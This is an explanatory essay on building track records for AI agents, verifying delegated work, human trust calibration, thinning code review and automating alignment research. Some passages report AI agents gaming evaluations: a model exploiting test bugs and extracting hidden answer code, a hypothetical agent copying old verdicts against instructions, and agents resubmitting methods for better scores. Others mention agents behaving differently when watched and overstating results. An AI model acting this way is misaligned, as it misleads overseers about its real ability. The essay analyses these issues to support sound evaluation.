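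Townsend also showed that random audits can be better for both sides than a fixed rule. However, Saig and colleagues found that the buyer can always improve such a contract by inspecting less often and paying a larger bonus when the inspected work is good. For example, the buyer could inspect one answer in a million instead of one in ten, and raise the bonus enough to keep its expected value the same. As inspections become rarer, their cost approaches zero. One solution is to require that an inspection can only reduce the payment.

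### What breaks a record

A track record belongs to a particular version of a model. If the provider replaces that version, 190 good results in 200 may be weak evidence about the new one. The association can have the new version assess the same 200 roofs, as long as the surveyors' verdicts aren't in its files. If that isn't possible, the association can give the old record less weight, for example by counting it as 19 good results in 20, though how much weight it deserves is a matter of judgment. If a surveyor then checks ten of the new version's answers and finds seven right, the estimated success rate is (19 + 7) ÷ (20 + 10), or about 87%.

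Harder tasks can lower the success rate even if the agent stays the same. An agent that judges 95% of tiled roofs and 70% of flat ones correctly has a success rate of 92.5% when 90% of the roofs are tiled. If the association takes over an estate where 80% of the roofs are flat, the agent's success rate there will be only 75%.

The opposite problem arises when people check only the easy cases. If a surveyor skips every roof that needs scaffolding, the record will mostly cover bungalows. The association should either pay for the scaffolding or state that it has no record for tall buildings.

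The most dangerous gap in a track record is that it can miss rare disasters. Suppose one answer in 500 leads to a collapse that costs $2 million. Collapses would then cost an average of $4,000 per roof, ten times the price of a survey, yet there is a 67% chance of seeing none in the first 200 roofs. Even if 1,000 roofs stay up, the collapse rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the rule of three. The association should therefore survey every roof whose collapse could kill someone, however good the agent's record is.

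A record from audited tasks can also mislead if the agent behaves differently when it expects a check.

### Scoring rules can decide the result

People can agree on what an agent did and still disagree about its record. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that it completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

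| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest would put it far ahead of both.

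The housing association could face the same choice on a small scale. Suppose the agent got 4 of its 18 good results by copying a surveyor's old verdict from the files, against instructions. Its success rate would be 90% (18 of 20) if the association counted copying as a success, 70% (14 of 20) if it counted copying as a failure, and 88% (14 of 16) if it excluded those four roofs.

If the association wants to know how the agent will do on roofs that nobody has surveyed, it has a reason to discard the four copied answers, because they are not evidence of the agent's judgment. But if the agent copied mainly when a roof was difficult, the remaining roofs will be easier than the full set. METR had this problem when it discarded cheating attempts and was left with no data on several long tasks. The association should report all three rates and choose its main rule before it sees which one makes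 the agent look best.

### Surgeons, fund managers and forecasters

Records of human experts have similar problems. England's National Health Service first published death rates for individual surgeons' patients in June 2013. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* describes the concern that many surgeons perform too few operations for these rates to show which surgeons are dangerous, and that normal-looking figures could create "false complacency".

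The arithmetic supports that concern. If the average surgeon loses 2% of patients, a surgeon who loses 4% still has a 23% chance of losing no more than two in 100 operations, and so looking average or better. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* cites an analysis of 2,724 physicians at 51 Illinois hospitals, in which the median reliability of the measures was only 0.1 after 30 months of detailed records. By the formula for averaging readers' scores, reaching 0.8 would take 36 times as much data, or 90 years of records.

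A surgeon's record also depends on which patients they treat. Some hospitals receive sicker people, and *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* points out that referral patterns and other differences can distort results even after statistical adjustment. A surgeon who accepts the most difficult cases can have a worse record than a less skilled colleague.

The best record among fund managers or on a forecasting leaderboard is partly due to luck. If 1,000 managers each have a 50% chance of beating the market in any year, about one will beat it ten years in a row without any skill. A company that keeps the best of 50 agents should likewise expect that agent to do worse in future. Luck can also affect many results at once. After a mild winter, hundreds of "can wait" answers may look right, though many would have proved wrong in a harsh winter.

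Forecasters are easier to compare fairly than surgeons because they can all answer the same questions, and so can agents. If the association gives two agents the same 100 roofs and they disagree about 15, it can survey those 15 to find out which agent is more accurate. The comparison is fair because both agents had the same cases, but it doesn't measure how often they are both wrong about the other 85.

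### How people extend trust

People often give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them, often without keeping a scored record of the agents' work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

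Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. But the software asks for approval by default, so some of the increase may come from people changing a setting. People who kept getting bad results may also have stopped using the agent before they reached 750 sessions. The study measures how much freedom people gave the agent, but can't show whether the agent's work justified it.

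Approvals are poor evidence of quality too. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, but the company also suspects that approval fatigue contributes to the high rate. A delegator who logged each approval as a success would give the agent an excellent record without checking its work.

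Experiments suggest that people also update their trust too slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. They changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule implies. Suppose someone expects 80% accuracy, with the confidence that comes from seeing eight good results in ten, and then sees five in the next ten. Their estimate should fall to 65%, but with half the adjustment it would fall only to about 72%.

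Participants also carried their confidence in the AI from one task to the next, even though its accuracy differed between tasks. For every 10 percentage points more confidence they had at the end of one task, they began the next with 3 to 4 points more. A housing association might similarly trust an agent's judgment about roofs because it writes good letters to tenants.

People sometimes overreact to errors instead. Biswas and colleagues describe earlier research on algorithm aversion, in which people rejected an algorithm after seeing it make a few errors, even when it was better than the alternative. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) also cites two studies in which people judged an AI system less accurate after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a hard one.

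Mittal and colleagues found that people who had experienced a particular kind of failure by an AI agent considered it less serious than people who had only read about it, and were more willing to delegate again. However, the study recruited frequent users of agents, so it would have missed anyone who had given up on them after a bad failure.

Whether to trust an agent also depends on the stakes. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students trusted the same agent with some tasks but not others, and were especially wary of actions that other people would see and that the students couldn't undo. Their caution is sensible, because a good record doesn't make a mistake easier to reverse.

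AI agents can also learn to trust each other. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), the more capable models checked a teammate 60 to 85% less once it had a good record, and were slow to trust it again after a failure. Some agents kept checking everything, but they were more likely to fail because they were indecisive than because they trusted wrongly. If the association uses a second agent to review the first, it should therefore set a fixed share of answers to review instead of letting the reviewer decide.

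It can also set rules for how much to trust the AI. For example, it might survey 20% of the answers until the whole interval for the error rate is below 10%, then survey 10%. It would return to 20% after a model update, a change in the kinds of roof, or two wrong answers in one month. With about eight surveys a month and a 5% error rate, a month with two or more wrong answers would happen by chance about once every year and a half. If the error rate jumped to 25%, the chance of two or more in the first month would be 63%.

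## Whether to delegate only work that can be checked

The housing association can build a track record because it has a thousand roofs and a surveyor who can inspect them. The owners considering Poland will enter the country only once, so they will never have one for the agent's advice. Some people would tell them to delegate only work that somebody can check, and so not to ask for that advice at all.

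### The case for the rule

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) turns this advice into a procedure called contract-first decomposition. Before handing over a task, the delegator decides how to verify the outcome. If the outcome would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator splits the task into smaller ones and decides how to verify each of those. The delegator stops splitting when every piece can be checked with an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

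A delegator who can verify a result precisely doesn't need to trust whoever produced it, and can use the cheapest agent whose work passes. Precise verification matters even more when agents hire other agents. If the owners' agent pays a second agent for a demand forecast, the owners rely on the first agent to have checked it. They could ask for the test result if there were a precise test, but otherwise they get only the first agent's impression of the second agent's work.

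Delegating only work that can be checked also looks more attractive as agents produce more. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. The first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced output that people could judge in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, more work falls into what the paper calls the runaway risk zone, where automation is cheap but nobody can afford to verify the results. Companies still have a reason to use agents there, because they keep the savings while other people bear some of the harm. This argument is theoretical, and the size of the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify is an open question.

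Martin Monperrus, who writes about software, makes the same point about research papers. An AI system can draft fifty in the few hours a careful reader needs to evaluate one. He expects overloaded reviewers to start approving work without reading it, and his rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". He proposes having AI do the checking, and doesn't ask anyone to delegate less. Catalini and colleagues warn against this because AI checkers can share the blind spots of the systems they check.

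Elsewhere in the paper, Tomašev and colleagues also apply their rule less strictly. They accept that tasks such as open-ended research need either a highly trusted agent or expensive human oversight. For subjective tasks, such as designing a logo, they expect a person to give feedback over several rounds. If the parties disagree about whether the work is good enough, a panel of experts or AI agents could decide, and the agent could lose a deposit it paid in advance.

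### Splitting the Polish memo

The owners can try the rule on their memo by listing its parts and looking for a check on each.

| Part of the memo | Check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Haulage and warehouse costs | Open the dated quotes | Whether prices will rise |
| Survey of 400 buyers | Recount the answers | Whether people who said they would buy will do so |
| Rivals' exclusive contracts | Ask the retailers | Whether a rival will respond by cutting its prices |
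| Expected profit of each option | Recalculate it | Whether the chance of strong demand is really 60% |
| Advice to enter now | None | Whether a possible €4 million profit justifies risking €2 million |

The checks are worth doing because a wrong haulage price could change the answer. But the owners most wanted help with the entries in the last column. They could split the 60% into smaller forecasts, such as the chance that the largest chain will stock the product, but however far they split it, no automated test can settle any of the pieces before they have to decide.

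The work as a whole can also fail even when every part passes its check. If the memo doesn't mention that Polish law requires a different label, checking the listed parts won't reveal the omission. Someone has to judge whether the list is complete, and that judgment is as hard to verify as the original advice.

If the owners follow the rule strictly, they will let the agent collect the quotes and run the survey, and then weigh the evidence themselves. That may be sensible, but the rule gives them no reason to think they will weigh it better than the agent would.

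### Compared with a human adviser

People have long bought advice they couldn't check. Economists call such advice a credence good. If the owners reject the agent's memo, they may hire a consultant whose memo is just as hard to judge. Those who favour wider delegation therefore compare the agent with the person who would otherwise do the work.

Suppose a consultant charges €10,000 and gives the wrong recommendation 25% of the time, while an agent costs €100 and is wrong 30% of the time. Then:

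expected cost = fee + error rate × cost of an error

The agent saves €9,900 in fees, but its error rate is five percentage points higher. It is cheaper overall only if an error costs less than €198,000 (€9,900 ÷ 0.05).

| Cost of an error | Expected cost with the consultant | Expected cost with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | €22,500 | €15,100 |
| €198,000 | €59,500 | €59,500 |
| €2.6 million | €660,000 | €780,100 |

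The last row fits the Polish decision. If demand is weak, entering loses €2 million while licensing would have earned €600,000. At these error rates, the owners should pay the consultant.

But nobody knows the error rates. If the agent is wrong 35% of the time, the break-even point falls to €99,000, and if it is wrong 25% of the time or less, the agent is cheaper whatever an error costs. The owners would need about 640 scored recommendations each from the consultant and the agent to tell an error rate of 25% from one of 30% by the usual standard of two standard errors. Few companies make that many market-entry decisions, and the outcomes would take years to arrive.

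Partial checks reduce both advisers' error rates. Suppose half of each one's wrong recommendations come from factual mistakes, and checking the facts catches 90% of those. The agent's error rate falls from 30% to 16.5%, and the consultant's falls from 25% to 13.75%. The gap between them shrinks to 2.75 points, so the agent is now cheaper when an error costs up to €360,000. Checking part of a memo can therefore make it safer to delegate the rest, even when people can't check it.

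A consultant also has a reputation to protect, and the owners may be able to sue over careless advice. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to offer something similar for AI by insuring the results of an agent's work. An insurer wouldn't know the error rates at first either, but unlike the owners, it could learn them from thousands of customers.

Average error rates don't show whether many companies will make the same mistake. Different consultants make different mistakes, but if a thousand companies ask the same AI model about Poland, they may all make the same mistake. Tomašev and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on a few models could cause many failures at once. This matters more to a regulator, or to a bank that has lent money to all thousand companies, than to any one company.

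### Delegating part of the work

The owners could ask the agent for options and make the decision themselves. This suits choices that depend on how much risk they can bear, which the agent can't look up. However, the agent still makes part of the decision by choosing which options to list. If it leaves out licensing, the owners may carefully choose between two worse options.

They could also set limits based on the stakes and on whether they can undo the result. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents draft an email more freely than send one. The owners can sometimes change a decision to bring it within the limits. If they rent a small warehouse for six months and can't lose more than €150,000, the agent becomes the cheaper adviser under the original error rates. The trial also produces sales figures, which let them check part of the forecast. These limits work less well when an agent makes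 many small decisions. If it sets 5,000 prices slightly too low, no single price looks important enough to review.

A stricter approach is to delegate only work that the delegator could do themselves. A sales director who has launched products in three countries will notice when a memo allows two weeks for negotiations that usually take six months. But this rule excludes the people who need help most, such as a first-time exporter who can't write the memo and may be unable to afford someone who can. A delegator who could do the work also may still not take the time to check it.

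### Why people may skip the checks that matter

All of these approaches rely on somebody to check carefully when an error would cause a large loss. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a rational employee may not check carefully, because her employer bears much of the loss.

In an illustrative example, an employee gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI gets it right 65% of the time. Success instead of failure is worth 14 units to her and 26 to her employer. Suppose she is so poor at spotting errors that checking isn't worth her time. Delegating then lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, so she loses 1.4 units on average. If doing the task herself would take 1.5 units of effort, she still gains 0.1 overall by delegating. Her employer loses 2.6 units through the extra errors and gains only 0.45 from her saved effort.

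A better AI system can make this worse. If the work takes only 1 unit of effort, she does it herself when the AI is right 65% of the time. After an upgrade to 70%, she gives up only 0.7 units of success by delegating, so she delegates everything. Her employer is 1 unit worse off than before the upgrade.

When an employee gets slightly better at checking, her employer can also end up worse off. She may start delegating work she used to do herself and checking the results, but still miss too many errors. The employer gains only when she checks well enough. With AI, a slow worker who reliably spots mistakes can reach a standard she couldn't reach alone, while a fast worker who misses them can fall below it.

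These predictions are about rational people. The paper also cites findings that suggest people often fail to check carefully when they most need to. In experiments, people relied more on AI advice when tasks were harder and less predictable, even though the AI was less accurate on those tasks. Other research found that people checked less carefully under time pressure or mental strain.

That supports the restrictive view, but a ban has the same weakness. An employee who gains by delegating will be tempted to ignore it, and her employer may not be able to tell who wrote the memo. In the model, rewarding employees for visible checking narrowed the range of cases in which AI lowered the quality of their work. But with a strategy memo, the employer can see only that someone opened the sources, not whether they thought about them.

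### When reviewers get twice as much work

Software companies were among the first to face this problem on a large scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

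| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

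Even so, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the rate of follow-up fixes. Many of the old reviews may have been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers may have replaced them well, or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but their measures would miss hidden defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company was also unusually well placed, with many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools.

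Human review may be declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations, people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for it. Developer interviews reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggested that the growing number of pull requests may push people to use AI for reviewing.

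Code is a favourable case because developers can test it automatically and undo a bad change in minutes. If a company doubled its output of strategy memos and its managers began approving them without comment, it would have no count of reversed changes. The flat reversal rate is therefore weak evidence that thinner review is safe for work that is hard to check.

### Losing the skill to judge

To judge the Polish memo, someone at the company needs to know how retailers bargain and how long a launch takes. People often learn this by writing such memos and seeing what happens. If agents write them all, fewer people will be able to recognise a bad one.

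Tomašev and colleagues connect this with what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. When machines take over the routine work, people are left with the difficult exceptions but no longer get the practice they need to handle them. Catalini and colleagues add that companies may stop training beginners, because agents do the simple tasks beginners used to learn from. Neither paper measures the effect.

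Some direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, who compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced AI tools. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall.

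Even a moderate loss of skill would matter to the owners. If their best reviewer caught 50% of the agent's bad memos instead of 70%, the number that got through would rise by two thirds.

Delegating only checkable work doesn't clearly prevent this. People keep the final judgment, but agents take over the cost tables and competitor profiles that teach junior employees what a realistic figure looks like. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that an agent would normally do. A junior employee could write every tenth memo before seeing the agent's version. The company would lose some of the savings but get regular comparisons between the two versions.

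### The pull towards what is measurable

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure well. If the employer strongly rewards the measured duties, employees spend less time on the others. For example, teachers who are paid by test results may teach less of what the tests leave out. An employer may therefore do better to pay a flat wage even when a good measure exists, or to put the measurable and unmeasurable duties in separate jobs.

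Restricting agents to checkable work could have a similar effect on a whole company. An agent might compare forty hauliers' prices for €5, while a manager still needs a week to judge whether the product suits Polish tastes. Managers may then ask for more price comparisons and base more decisions on them, because they are cheap and look rigorous. But agents could also save the manager a week of comparing prices, which she could spend studying Polish tastes. The outcome probably depends on what the company rewards.

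The software company's experience partly fits Holmström and Milgrom's theory. Its goal counted pull requests but not reviewing, and reviewing became less thorough. The extra volume of work to review could alone explain that, so the case doesn't show that the goal caused it. Developers don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work, since the median size of a pull request rose from 35 to 61 lines.

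Dividing work into separate jobs may suit AI agents well. A company could give the agents the work it can measure and leave the judgments to people whose pay doesn't depend on how many memos they approve.

### Automating AI safety research

The stakes are unusually high in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Some of its problems can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

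For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved results on a test they had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety also proposed methods, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. However, the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

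The experiment is a good example of contract-first delegation because the agents had to describe each method before they saw its results, and a separate program scored the methods. The overall score was a geometric mean, so, as with a gate in a rubric, a method that made no progress on one test scored zero however well it did on the others. Monitoring flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

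All this still depended on people choosing good tests. When agents worked towards a single test, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. As with the memo, people still had to make the hard judgment, in this case whether the tests captured what people mean by deception. The researchers say their results may not apply to open-ended research without such tests.

Many of the most important questions have no agreed test, such as whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has thought to create, or whether the evidence is strong enough to justify releasing it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that using agents on such questions could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments. Training may remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Agents may also make unfamiliar errors, offer arguments that people can't follow,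 and make the same mistakes as one another.

Even correct studies can lead to a wrong conclusion. If ten tests for deception all rely on the model not realising that it is being tested, their agreement is weak evidence. Even capable experimenters can easily overstate their results. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents claimed that no method could work after only a few had failed.

In a 2025 essay on whether AI can safely automate alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes experimental work from conceptual work, which is harder to evaluate. He suggests that automating the experimental work first could help people automate the rest safely. The results of the ten-fault study are encouraging for the first step but provide little evidence about the second.

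A strict rule would stop after that first step and leave the unmeasured questions to people. This would be risky if AI companies also automated the research that makes their systems more capable, where feedback is easier to get. Chen and colleagues themselves worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability. A small group of human researchers might then have less and less time to answer the questions no test can settle.

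Comparing agents with people doesn't make delegation look safe either. Human researchers can't verify their own answers to these questions, but even a small difference in error rates could matter more than the money saved by delegating. If a wrong safety assessment would cost $10 billion, a difference of one percentage point in the error rate changes the expected cost by $100 million, far more than any saving in researchers' pay. Releasing a dangerous system would also be hard to undo. A company that limits delegation according to the stakes and how easily mistakes can be reversed would therefore start by keeping this decision with people.

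*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* says that developers must train agents to do hard-to-check tasks reliably before delegating such work to them, which is difficult without a dependable way to tell good answers from bad ones. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a test. That would make more of the research checkable, but somebody would first have to notice the failure.
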